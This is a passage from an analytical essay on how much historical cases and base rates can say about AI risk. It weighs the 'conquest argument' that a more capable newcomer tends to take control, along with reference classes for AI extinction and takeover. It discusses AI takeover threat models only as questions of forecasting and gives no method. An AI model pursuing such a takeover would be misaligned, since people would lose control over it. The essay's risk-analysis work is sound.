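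The conquest argument avoids this objection, because unequal societies have met many times. Popper had no quarrel with laws about events that recur, even trivial ones. He suggested, for example, that if two armies are about equally well armed and led, and one has far more men, the other never wins. (His separate argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is harder for an AI forecaster to avoid.)

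### Smith and Devereaux on lessons from the past

In 2022 the economics blogger Noah Smith and the historian Bret Devereaux argued about what people commit themselves to when they draw a historical analogy. Devereaux, who studies the ancient Mediterranean, had compared the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 with seizures of power in ancient Greek cities. One lesson he drew was that would-be tyrants keep trying until they succeed.

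In *On the wisdom of the historians* (2022), Smith called this a predictive theory that needed testing. Richard Nixon resigned and left politics, and some dictators have given up power. Smith wanted someone to search the historical record for traits, identifiable in advance, that distinguish those who persist from those who give up. Without such tests, he argued, historians can choose whichever analogy suits their politics. He compared their lessons to what the economist Paul Pfleiderer calls "chameleons", models that their creators present as thought experiments but people later apply to the real world.

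Devereaux replied in *On the Wisdom of Noah Smith* (2022) that historians offer examples to think with, not predictions. They argue that something happened before and had a certain result, so something similar happening now may have the same result. They attach no probability to this because they think there are too many unknown factors to calculate one. He added that newspaper editors tend to cut words like "sometimes", which leaves a generic sentence that readers can take for a law.

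Devereaux also argued that turning historical records into data loses information. His main example is democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely fight each other. He thinks the theory has considerable merit. An early study counts the United States as a democracy from 1776 but Britain only from 1832, so it does not count the War of 1812 as a war between democracies, although an elected parliament held most of the power in Britain and many people in the United States were enslaved. The Mongolian steppe was very violent but produced almost no written records, so it looks peaceful on a map of all known battles that Devereaux describes.

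One example is enough to support "may happen", as Devereaux says. Kokotajlo's "occasionally" is a similar claim and also needs little evidence. But Devereaux concluded that some concern about would-be tyrants was warranted, and how much is warranted depends on how likely they are to try again. A government dividing its money between preparing for an AI takeover and for a pandemic needs at least a rough probability of each. So Smith's demand for a test is fair whenever somebody offers an analogy as a reason to act.

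The loss of information is also a weak argument for preferring a single example, which gives a lot of detail about one case but omits all the others, whereas a count keeps a little information about each. Devereaux's examples do show that a percentage can hide difficult decisions. Suppose a forecaster lists ten encounters, and the weaker side clearly lost control in five and clearly kept it in two. The other three resemble Afonso's seizure of ports, and historians could reasonably classify them either way. The weaker side therefore lost control in 50 to 80 percent of cases, depending on how those three are classified. Because "usually" is false at 50 percent, the forecaster should report both figures.

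### Pitt's dilemma and Burian's reply

Philosophers of science face the same problem when they use a few episodes to support general claims about how science works. Pitt, in *The Problem with Case Studies*, presents it as a dilemma. If a philosopher chooses a case because it illustrates a claim, the evidence has probably been made to fit. If the philosopher starts with a case, they cannot get from it to a general claim, because it is unreasonable to generalise from one case, or even two or three. Both objections can be made to Kokotajlo's argument from three conquests.

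Pitt adds that concepts change. An observation used to be something a person saw. It now includes pictures of Jupiter's moon Io that computers on Earth make from a space probe's data. Forecasters have a similar problem with the word "control". The Inca emperor lost control when Pizarro's men seized him. If an elected government in 2060 routinely follows AI advice it cannot evaluate, people could disagree about whether it has lost control in the same sense, and so about whether the two cases should be counted together.

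Burian's reply, *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, argues that the dilemma should worry only people who want universal rules. He recommends studying cases in groups, either by following one problem over time or by comparing how different laboratories approached it. Such groups can support valid but limited generalisations. For example, the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod disagreed about whether anything could act directly on a gene. They settled the question by combining Jacob's methods for transferring genes between bacteria with Monod's methods for studying the enzyme that digests lactose. Burian concludes that scientists who disagree about theory should look for tools that identify precisely the thing in dispute, but he does not expect the details of this case to help people who work on very different systems.

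A single case can also correct a claim that is too broad. Burian thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to experiments that test or support theories. The biologist Jean Brachet began mapping nucleic acids in embryos and cells in 1927, with almost no theory to guide him. By 1952 he had strong evidence that cells need plentiful RNA to make large amounts of protein. His case is enough to show that important experiments need not start from a theory. Burian also says such experiments are common, which may well be true, but one case cannot establish that.

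Burian accepts that his limited generalisations still risk hasty conclusions and biased samples. To deal with bias, Scholl and Räz, in *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science*, recommend stating the criteria for choosing cases, so that others can check whether the criteria favour the claim. A forecaster can easily do this. Their answer to the complaint about small numbers is weaker. They say that researchers gradually improve their concepts by comparing them with cases. This may be how good research proceeds, but a claim revised to fit every known case, like the law Dray's logician ended up with, still needs a test on a new one.

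### Whether a famous case is relevant

Even a well-documented case may be irrelevant to the claim it is supposed to support. Bolinska and Martin argue in *Negotiating History* that a case is suitable evidence about a factor only if that factor largely accounts for the outcome. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington reported that the sun bent starlight as Einstein had predicted. Some historians think he discarded measurements because he wanted to restore scientific ties with Germany after the war. The episode cannot teach us much about how scientists respond to evidence if he would have endorsed Einstein whatever the measurements were, but it can if he had good technical reasons to distrust the ones he discarded.

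By the same test, the conquest of a state is evidence about the effect of superior capability only if a less capable attacker would probably have failed.

Cases often become famous for reasons that have little to do with their value as evidence. Bolinska and Martin (2021), in *The tragedy of the canon*, give an example from the history of optics. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a French prize competition with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that the theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another judge did the experiment and found the spot.

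Philosophers used this story to argue that scientists are especially impressed by successful predictions of new phenomena. But the philosopher John Worrall examined the sources and found that the judges had been impressed mainly by how well the theory explained an effect they already knew. The judges who thought light was made of particles kept that view, at least for some time. The conquests of Mexico and Peru became famous because they were so dramatic, so their fame is not evidence of whether they were typical.

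### Laudan's project and the case for counting

In the 1980s the philosopher Larry Laudan and his colleagues tried to test claims about science more systematically. According to *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science* (McAllister 2018), they collected some 250 hypotheses about scientific change from the work of Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend, Imre Lakatos and Laudan himself, then commissioned case studies to test 32 of them.

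McAllister thinks this was the wrong method, because nearly all of the 32 hypotheses were about correlations. One was that younger scientists are the first to accept a revolutionary theory. A single episode cannot show whether that is generally true or how strong the tendency is.

The philosopher David Hull and two colleagues had tested a similar hypothesis on 67 British scientists. They recorded how old each was in 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and when each first accepted evolution, if they ever did. Those who had accepted it by 1869 had an average age of 39.6 in 1859, compared with 48.1 for those who had not. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and among those who accepted evolution, older scientists changed their minds as quickly as younger ones. Hull and his colleagues concluded that the evidence was, on balance, against the hypothesis. Their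 sample revealed a weak tendency that a biography of one old professor could have exaggerated or hidden, depending on whether he was stubborn or open-minded.

Laudan's group had ruled out experiments because nobody can manipulate the past, but McAllister points out that Hull's count required no manipulation. One of the group's own "case studies" was a similar count, of 69 chemists and their conversion to the oxygen theory of combustion.

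A list of striking exceptions has the same weakness as a list of striking examples. Laudan had also argued against scientific realism, the view that theories succeed because they correctly identify real things. He listed thirteen theories that he considered successful although they referred to things that do not exist, such as the aether. McAllister replies that these could be outliers, and that successful theories may still usually identify real things. Similarly, neither thirteen conquests nor thirteen small states that stayed independent beside powerful neighbours would settle whether the weaker side usually loses control.

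McAllister thinks case studies still have an important use in suggesting hypotheses. He gives the example of John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in the 1850s. Snow began by studying a small number of people closely. The disease seemed to attack the digestive tract first, and few people in buildings with a private water supply caught it, so he suspected contaminated water. He then collected a few facts about a large number of Londoners and found that the pattern of cases fitted his hypothesis. McAllister thinks using case studies this way avoids Pitt's dilemma, because they aren't meant to establish the general claim.

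This solution works only if there are enough cases to count. Snow had a whole city of them, but someone who studies the industrial revolution and suspects that economic revolutions permanently speed up growth has only one other case to check this against, the farming revolution.

### How far one case can stand for others

A forecaster who cannot draw on many cases needs some other reason to think that the known cases resemble the rest. Currie, in *Doing History & Philosophy of Science like Paleontology*, says that the support a sample gives depends on its size relative to the class and on how varied the class is likely to be. He expects science to be varied because each field's development depends on its own past, so he thinks general claims about science need large samples. Societies also depend on their own pasts, so the same warning applies to conquests.

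Currie's first condition matters less for claims about most cases than for exact laws, as Wrinch and Jeffreys argued in their reply to Broad. His second condition matters more to a forecaster with only three cases, who needs strong grounds to expect the class to be uniform.

Biologists often generalise from a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, to many others because related species inherit features from common ancestors. Schindler and Scholl (2020) argue in *Historical Case Studies* that philosophers can similarly generalise from episodes in science because scientists inherit methods from their teachers and colleagues.

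Schindler and Scholl's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s. He compared two divisions of a maternity clinic, with death rates of about 10 percent and 3 percent, and concluded that doctors were carrying infectious material from autopsies to their patients. His methods closely match those that John Stuart Mill described, although there is no sign that he had read Mill. Schindler and Scholl think both men most likely drew on a shared scientific tradition. If so, Semmelweis's work is also evidence of how other researchers in that tradition reasoned.

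The Spanish conquests may form a similar lineage. If Pizarro copied Cortés, studying Cortés is a good way to learn about Pizarro, but the copying also makes their successes less independent.

AI systems do not descend from Spanish expeditions, so a forecaster needs another reason to generalise from one to the other. Schindler and Scholl also allow for this possibility. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both had to solve the problem of flight, so studying one can help us understand the other. A forecaster could similarly argue that AI systems would face the same problems as the conquerors and solve them in the same way. But the Spaniards were few and needed local allies, while AI systems that can run as millions of copies might need human allies much less, in which case this part of the comparison would fail.

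A close study of an atypical case can also be valuable. Little (2009), in *Generalizations in history*, discusses a history of Montaillou, a small French village, based on Inquisition records from the early fourteenth century. Even if Montaillou was unlike other villages, studying it can add to the known reasons why people acted as they did. Similarly, one unusual conquest could show AI forecasters a route to losing control that they had not considered, but it would not show how likely that route is.

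### Comparing a handful of cases

Some researchers compare a few cases, as Theda Skocpol did in her study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. These comparisons often use rules that Mill proposed. A factor present in both of two cases cannot explain why their outcomes differed, and a factor present in only one cannot be the common cause of an outcome they share.

In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson objected that this reasoning assumes that causes always produce their effects, the records contain no errors, each outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. These assumptions rarely hold in real societies.

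The first assumption alone can cause serious mistakes. Suppose that guns raise an attacker's chance of success from 20 to 60 percent, and that a historian compares two independent attacks in which the attackers had guns. The chance that one attack succeeds and the other fails is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. So almost half the time, a historian following Mill's rule would dismiss guns as a cause, even though guns tripled the attackers' chances.

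The political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett defended research on small numbers of cases in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005). They pointed out that, besides comparing outcomes, researchers can trace the steps within each case, for example to find out whether the defenders gave up because of gunfire or because their allies had changed sides. George and Bennett also defended contingent generalisations, which are claims that hold only under stated conditions, such as "A small force can capture the capital when an epidemic has struck and the ruling family is divided."

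Adding conditions makes a claim more realistic but leaves fewer cases to support it. Three yes-or-no conditions divide the possible cases into eight types, and five conditions divide them into 32. Three conquests can belong to at most three of the eight types, so at least five types have no cases. With enough conditions, the claim applies to only one case, like Dray's law about Louis XIV. A forecaster should therefore use only a few conditions and choose them before looking at how the cases turned out.

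### Choosing between a count, a close study and a narrower claim

The right method depends on what the claim says.

| Type of claim | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | A small force can take over a large state. | Study one case closely to make sure that it really happened that way. |
| It always happens | A far weaker society always loses control. | Look for one clear counterexample. |
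| It usually happens | A far weaker society usually loses control within 25 years. | Count the cases, including those in which it kept control. |
| One thing makes another more likely | Rulers who face internal revolts are more likely to fall to outsiders. | Study a few cases to see how this might work, then compare rates with and without revolts. |
| History as a whole has a direction | Control always passes to more capable beings in the end. | Rewrite it as a claim about events that recur, with a time limit. |

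Forecasters should narrow a claim about how often something happens if they cannot find enough cases, or if the cases are too varied for one overall rate to be informative. They can cover fewer kinds of case, add a condition, or replace "usually" with "can". The narrower claim must still cover the case they want to forecast. A claim about states weakened by epidemics, for example, might not.

A single count would suit the narrow version of the conquest argument. The middle version covers such varied encounters that it would be better to count attacks separately from peaceful contacts, and encounters with epidemics separately from those without. No count is possible yet for the part of the broad version that concerns AI. Until there is better evidence about AI itself, the conquests support the claim that a more capable newcomer can take control, but not that it usually will.

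The claim that "technologies that transform the economy spread slowly" also needs a count of cases, which is much easier to obtain because there are records of how quickly people adopted railways, telephones, cars, computers and many other technologies. A close study of electrification can suggest why adoption is sometimes slow, but forecasters who expect AI to spread slowly have little excuse for relying on electricity alone.

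## Choosing and counting the events

Forecasters usually know how the famous cases ended before they start counting, so it is easy for them to draw up a list that confirms what they already thought. Four steps make this harder:

1. Fix the rule for including a case before looking at how the cases turned out.
2. Look for cases where the outcome did not occur.
3. Record which codings are doubtful and which records are missing.
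4. Give less weight to cases that are not independent.

Without a fixed rule, the definition of a class can settle the result in advance. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2016 presidential election. The article put Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No member had ever won, because the definition excluded winners. The article started from a base rate of zero and raised its estimate to 3 percent because Trump was polling well.

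A list for the narrow version of the conquest argument can go wrong in the same way. In 1578 Moroccan forces destroyed a Portuguese army that had landed in Morocco, which counts against the claim only if the Portuguese were better armed. Knowing who won could sway that judgment, so a historian could give a colleague an inventory of each side's weapons, without the names or the outcome, and ask which side was better armed.

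Reassuring forecasts, like alarming ones, need a search that would also find counterexamples. A list of false alarms about writing, printing and the telephone provides little evidence about new alarms unless the search that produced it would also have found warnings that proved right, such as those about leaded petrol.

### Discounting linked cases

Suppose each case gives a noisy reading of the underlying rate, with variance σ². The average of n independent readings has variance σ²/n. If every pair of readings has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, at σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m gives the number of independent cases, m, that would be equally informative:

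m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Four cases with r = 0.5 therefore count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent cases. Three conquests with the same correlation count as 1.5, and a hundred would count as slightly less than 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. So after the first few Spanish expeditions, further ones add almost nothing, while an encounter from an unrelated part of the world could add nearly a whole case.

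Nobody can measure r reliably from three or four cases, so a forecaster has to judge it from what the cases share, such as the same weapons, the same epidemic or commanders who learned from each other. The forecaster should try both a low and a high value. Four cases count as 2.5 independent cases if r is 0.2 and about 1.2 if r is 0.8. The formula assumes that every pair of cases is equally linked. If some cases form a tight group and others stand apart, the forecaster should discount each group separately and add up the results.

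### Four failed denials of new technology

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both warn against trusting experts who confidently say that a technology is impossible or far away. Both cite the same three cases, and Yudkowsky adds a fourth. Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, largely agrees with their conclusion but thinks all four cases are less clear than they look.

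In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". Ord writes that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. But he adds in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way, that the exact timing is disputed, and that Rutherford may have been deliberately hiding a possible weapon. If he was, his remark isn't evidence of poor foresight.

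In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Within four years he was running the first reactor. Fermi may still have been well calibrated, because things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten, but nobody can tell without a fair sample of his other predictions.

The third story is that, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. The only evidence is a 1908 speech in which Wright said he had told his brother this in 1901. He may have invented the remark, misremembered it or made it in a moment of frustration. In any case it was private, so it is weak evidence about experts' public forecasts.

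Yudkowsky added the case of nuclear engineering as a whole, which surprised most of the world at Hiroshima. Aird pointed out that this was a secret wartime programme, and that the British, German and Soviet governments still had programmes of their own. He thought AI research was much more open. A reader replied that AI research might become less open before the most important advances, which would make the comparison stronger.

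The way the four cases were chosen is a bigger problem, and it would remain even if all four were perfectly clear. Aird guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky either looked for failed forecasts or picked them from a larger stock they already knew. Suppose experts have dismissed a technology a thousand times. There would be ten failures to find if they were right 99 percent of the time, and 990 if they were right 1 percent of the time. Someone searching for four failures would probably find them in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Four failures in four random draws would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that result is 96 percent if experts were right 1 percent of the time and one in a hundred million if they were right 99 percent of the time.

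The four cases are also linked, since three are about nuclear physics and Szilard appears in two of those. An effective number of 1.6 cases is a fair guess. Treating the nuclear cases as closely correlated (r = 0.8) and the Wright case as independent gives about 2.2.

Some of Aird's readers defended the original argument. One said that the Rutherford example is stronger if his dismissal provoked the discovery, since he could hardly have foreseen that. Another said that a correct but badly worded forecast misleads people as much as a wrong one. This is a good point about Fermi, because few listeners would take "remote" to mean ten percent. There was also a complaint that anyone can find an excuse for not counting a failed forecast as serious. That is fair too, and the remedy is to check successful forecasts as strictly as failed ones.

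The best defence is that Ord and Yudkowsky need to show only that such failures happen, not how often, and one genuine case is enough for that. One reader noted that selected cases can even set a minimum frequency if they come from a small enough set. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, and both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2 percent of those hundred did, even if someone picked these two on purpose.

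The four cases are enough to support Ord's claim as he worded it, that people should be sceptical of a technology that eminent scientists dismiss but should not bet their lives against it. A 2 percent chance of being wrong is a lot when lives are at stake. But the cases cannot show that experts' denials are usually wrong or less reliable than other people's, and they give no reason to expect advanced AI sooner than experts do.

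### How 414 societies became one informative case

A longer list of events is not always better. Some scholars think that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging each other, helped strangers cooperate and so made large societies possible. Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), using data on 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. They also counted impersonal forces that punish wrongdoing, such as karma. They found that social complexity had grown more than five times as fast before moralising gods appeared as afterwards, and concluded that the large societies came first.

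Only 12 of the 30 regions had data on complexity from both before and after the gods appeared. The researchers divided the history of these 12 into 200 time windows, about 17 per region, and compared growth rates across the windows. But neighbouring centuries in one place are hardly independent. If the correlation r between windows in the same region were 0.5, the 200 windows would provide about as much evidence as 23 independent ones. The regions were also linked to each other, for example by Buddhism, which reached several of them.

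Missing data were a more serious problem. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 records used, or 61 percent, listed belief in such gods as unknown or suspected unknown. The original analysis had changed all 490 to "absent", and the paper reporting that analysis did not mention the change.

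To see which came first, a researcher needs regions where people are known to have lacked moralising gods before they had them. Only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China, met this condition. In the other 11, the record went from "unknown" to "present".

The gaps were also concentrated in small societies without writing. Polynesian evidence suggests that Hawaiians believed in gods who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but the dataset dated the belief to the arrival of Europeans who could write it down. Treating a missing record as evidence that the belief was absent therefore makes the estimated date of the gods' first appearance later, when societies were already large.

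Beheim and colleagues showed how fragile the result was by moving each first appearance back by a century, the smallest unit in the data. The gods then came before the sharpest rise in complexity. Part of the reason is that in six regions the gods had arrived with conquerors or missionaries. When an empire took over the Deccan in India, for example, the data listed the whole empire's population as the region's, so the region's recorded population jumped from a few thousand to many millions within a century. Without those six regions, growth before and after the gods appeared was not clearly different, and reversing the original finding took a shift of 300 years. Because the shifts are assumptions too, these tests show only that the data could not establish which came first.

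The original team did have an argument for treating the lack of earlier evidence as informative. In 9 of the 12 regions, writing came before the first evidence of moralising gods, by an average of 400 years. If people wrote for centuries and never mentioned such gods, that is some evidence that they had none, though how much depends on what they wrote about, since tax records would be much less informative than prayers.

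An early reply from the original team, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, argued that the critics had mishandled cases in which gods spread by conquest or diffusion from already complex societies. The team retracted the original paper in 2021. According to the news site Retraction Watch, the team's own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions.

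Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) keep their main claim in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They report that the largest increases in social complexity still come before Big Gods after they corrected the coding, expanded the data and changed the statistical method. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) accept that they should have labelled many of the unknown records "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, instead of converting them during the analysis. They have since published 210 pages of notes on the evidence for each region. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) still consider the question unresolved in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*.

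The notes are an improvement because a critic can dispute each absence separately. But an inferred absence is weaker evidence than an observed one, so a table should distinguish between them.

A forecaster who counts conquests faces the same problem, since a failed expedition may have left no survivors to write about it. Suppose a list has 40 encounters, and the weaker side lost control in 10 and kept it in 6, while the outcome of the other 24 is unknown. Leaving out the unknowns gives a base rate of 62.5 percent. Counting them all as "kept control" gives 25 percent, and counting them all as "lost control" gives 85 percent. As with doubtful codings, the forecaster should report the whole range, unless there is evidence about what happened in the missing cases.

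### Which class does AI belong to?

Even a carefully made list of events can be the wrong one to use. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected base rates for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every domain. He calls the exercise rough and recommends the rates only as a starting point. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt counted wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters by the share of humanity they killed.

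The table compares rates over 50 years. Steinhardt's are annual, so the table assumes that they stay constant.

| Reference class | Outcome | Average | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and pandemics | Human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% | Freitas-Groff |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated | 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.5% | Freitas-Groff |
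| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 59% | Freitas-Groff |
| Inventions that might have looked threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6% | Freitas-Groff |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Extinction of an existing species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% | Freitas-Groff |
| Disasters since 1500 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | About 10% | Not given | Steinhardt |
| Disasters since 1500 | Death of at least 1% of humanity | About 64% | Not given | Steinhardt |

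(For AI incidents, Freitas-Groff's summary gives a maximum of 0.1 percent, but that is his ten-year figure. His highest annual rate implies about 0.5 percent over 50 years. He also warns that none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the incident data.)

The average for a newly arrived species is more than a thousand times the average for other extinction threats. Both classes are reasonable, because people argue that AI could cause extinction, like an asteroid, and it may also be a newcomer with greater abilities, like humans arriving in Australia. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, partly because arguments about AI risk are often about intelligence in general and so should also hold for animals.

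The high figures in that class all come from humans. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff divides this share by eight, the number of living great ape species, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and gets 6 percent. Dividing by 450, for all primates, gives 0.1 percent. Whether chimpanzees should be counted depends on the claim. If the claim is that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones, chimpanzees are a counterexample, because they are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. If it is about general intelligence, only humans qualify and the class has one member. Even counting humans as the cause of the extinctions is doubtful, since the research that Steinhardt follows attributes most of the extinctions in Eurasia to climate change.

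The estimates for inventions depend just as much on how someone counts them. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimated rate comes from a prior and the number of inventions that could have caused it but did not. Counting these individually, about 80 on Freitas-Groff's figures, gives 0.6 percent, while grouping them into nine categories gives 5 percent. Grouping is sensible if related inventions are not independent, but it raises the estimate eightfold without any new evidence.

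Steinhardt's count of mass-death events depends on the threshold. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but only 17 that killed at least 1 percent in under a decade. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, which implies a chance of about 2 percent a year. Raising the threshold to 10 percent of humanity lowers that chance to 0.2 percent a year.

He suspects that older disasters are missing from the record, because the recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even the rate of famines jumps, although better farming should have made them rarer. The disasters also overlap. Famine helped to start the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and many of the later deaths came from drought, famine and disease. None of these events involved AI, so the count measures how often large disasters of any kind occur. Someone who uses 0.2 percent a year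 as the rate for AI alone is assuming that AI is as dangerous as all the historical causes put together.

The conquest argument predicts a loss of control, which none of these classes measures. Freitas-Groff's closest figures are for the share of resources that a more capable newcomer takes. His averages over 50 years include 6 percent for new species and 20 percent for governments and corporations. A government that spends 20 percent of a country's income does not have a 20 percent chance of ruling it, so these shares are not probabilities of takeover.

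Averaging the classes' estimates hides most of this disagreement, and the result depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.1 percent is about 5 percent, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 percent. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff gets a 3.75 percent chance of extinction within 50 years with a weighted arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent with a geometric one.

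*Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends either using the simplest classes available or averaging over many, so that no single choice dominates. For AI, the classes give base rates that differ a thousandfold, so a forecaster should report them separately before combining them, and leave out those that measure a different outcome. The forecaster should also say which class the final figure relies on most and what the figure would be without that class. A report might say, "The base rate for extinction within 50 years is about 0.005 percent if AI resembles other extinction threats and about 7 percent if it resembles a newly arrived species. My estimate relies on the species class, in which all the high figures come from humans." This lets a reader who thinks AI is nothing like a new species see which number to reject.

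## Calculating what few events, or none, can show

A forecaster who has a fair list of cases can use simple arithmetic to work out how much the list should change someone's mind. This also works when the list is empty, as it is for nuclear wars since 1945, though an empty list is usually weaker evidence than people expect.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a reader gives the middle version of the conquest argument, the one about all human societies, a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. To raise that probability to 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 99.

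The likelihood ratios of independent cases multiply. If a reader starts out giving a claim a 1 percent probability, and each case is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, four cases multiply the odds by 81 and raise the probability to 45 percent. With a fifth case, the combined ratio is 243 and the probability is 71 percent. Even reaching 10 percent requires a combined ratio of 11, which takes three cases.

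| Likelihood ratio of each case | Cases needed from 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are small, so it is a mistake to dismiss a surprising claim merely because it rests on five cases. But a ratio of 3 is rare. The ratio would be 3 if the weaker side lost control in 75 percent of encounters when the claim is true and in 25 percent when it is false. A sceptic might reply that the weaker side loses control about half the time even if the claim is false. The ratio would then be 75 to 50, or 1.5, and the reader would need twelve cases instead of five.

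Failed conquests, where a society kept control, also count as evidence. If one hypothesis gives conquest a 75 percent chance and the other gives it 25 percent, each failure divides the odds in favour of the first by three. That cancels one conquest, so eight conquests and three failures shift the odds as much as five conquests alone. If the chances are 75 and 50 percent, a failure halves the odds, which more than cancels a conquest because a conquest multiplies them by only 1.5.

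Correlation between the cases reduces the total evidence. Five cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones, which would multiply the odds by roughly 6 and raise the reader's probability to only 6 percent.

Doubt about how the whole list was compiled can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the compiler picked only conquests that fit the claim. The list would then look the same whether the claim was true or false. This means the evidence has a probability of at least 10 percent even if the claim is false, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however long the list is. A reader who starts at 1 percent cannot get past about 9 percent. Near that limit, finding out how the compiler chose the cases is more useful than adding another hundred.

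### What a record without disasters can rule out

Suppose a disaster has the same chance, *p*, of happening every year, regardless of what happened before. The chance of *T* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*T*, which is close to e^(−*pT*) when *p* is small. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *pT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*T*

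If the annual risk were higher than 3/*T*, *T* years would pass without an event less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/*T* the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a rate above 3 percent, but a rate of 2 percent would be unsurprising. The rule works for more than about 30 patients. For ten patients, it gives a limit of 30 percent, while the exact limit is 26 percent.

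Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. After 81 years, the 95 percent upper limit on the annual risk is 3.7 percent, and at that rate the chance of nuclear use in war in the next fifty years would be 85 percent. Ruling out an annual risk of 1 percent at the same confidence level takes about 300 years without nuclear use in war, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

The limit of 3.7 percent a year is an upper bound, not an estimate of the risk. The nuclear record is also compatible with a risk of zero, so it gives no reason to think the risk is as high as the limit. The probability that the risk is below the limit also depends on the prior, so "95 percent confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95 percent.

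Each year without a disaster is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If the risk is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent a year, ten disaster-free years are only 1.1 times as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one. This likelihood ratio rises to about 2 after 80 years and about 15 after 300. A disaster in any given year is 10 times as probable under the higher risk, so a single one offsets about 250 disaster-free years. A forecaster can therefore reasonably raise their risk estimate much more after one catastrophe than they lower it after a decade without any.

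### When the prior matters more than the record

To turn a record with no events into a probability, a forecaster has to choose a prior for the annual risk. If the record covers only a few years, that choice can determine almost the whole result.

Under the rule of succession, which assumes a uniform prior, the chance that ten years without a disaster will be followed by another fifty is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 60/61. This simplifies to 11/61, or 18 percent, so the chance of at least one disaster in those fifty years is 82 percent.

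Another forecaster might have put the chance of a disaster in the first year at 1 in 1,000 before the record began. Under one convenient prior that matches this estimate, the chance of a disaster in the next year is 1/(1,000 + *n*) after *n* clear years. After ten clear years, the chance of another fifty is 1,009/1,059, so the chance of a disaster in those fifty years is 4.7 percent.

The table gives the chance of at least one disaster in the next fifty years.

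| Clear years so far | First-year chance of 1 in 2 (even prior) | First-year chance of 1 in 100 | First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 34% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 31% | 4.7% |
| 80 | 38% | 22% | 4.4% |
| 300 | 14% | 11% | 3.7% |

The three forecasters start far apart, and ten years of shared evidence hardly brings their forecasts closer. The one who began at 1 in 1,000 has learned almost nothing from those years, having already expected them to pass without an event. This forecaster would mislead readers by citing the ten years as the reason for a low forecast. Almost all of the 4.7 percent comes from the prior, so the forecaster needs to defend the prior.

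### Davidson's priors for AI timelines

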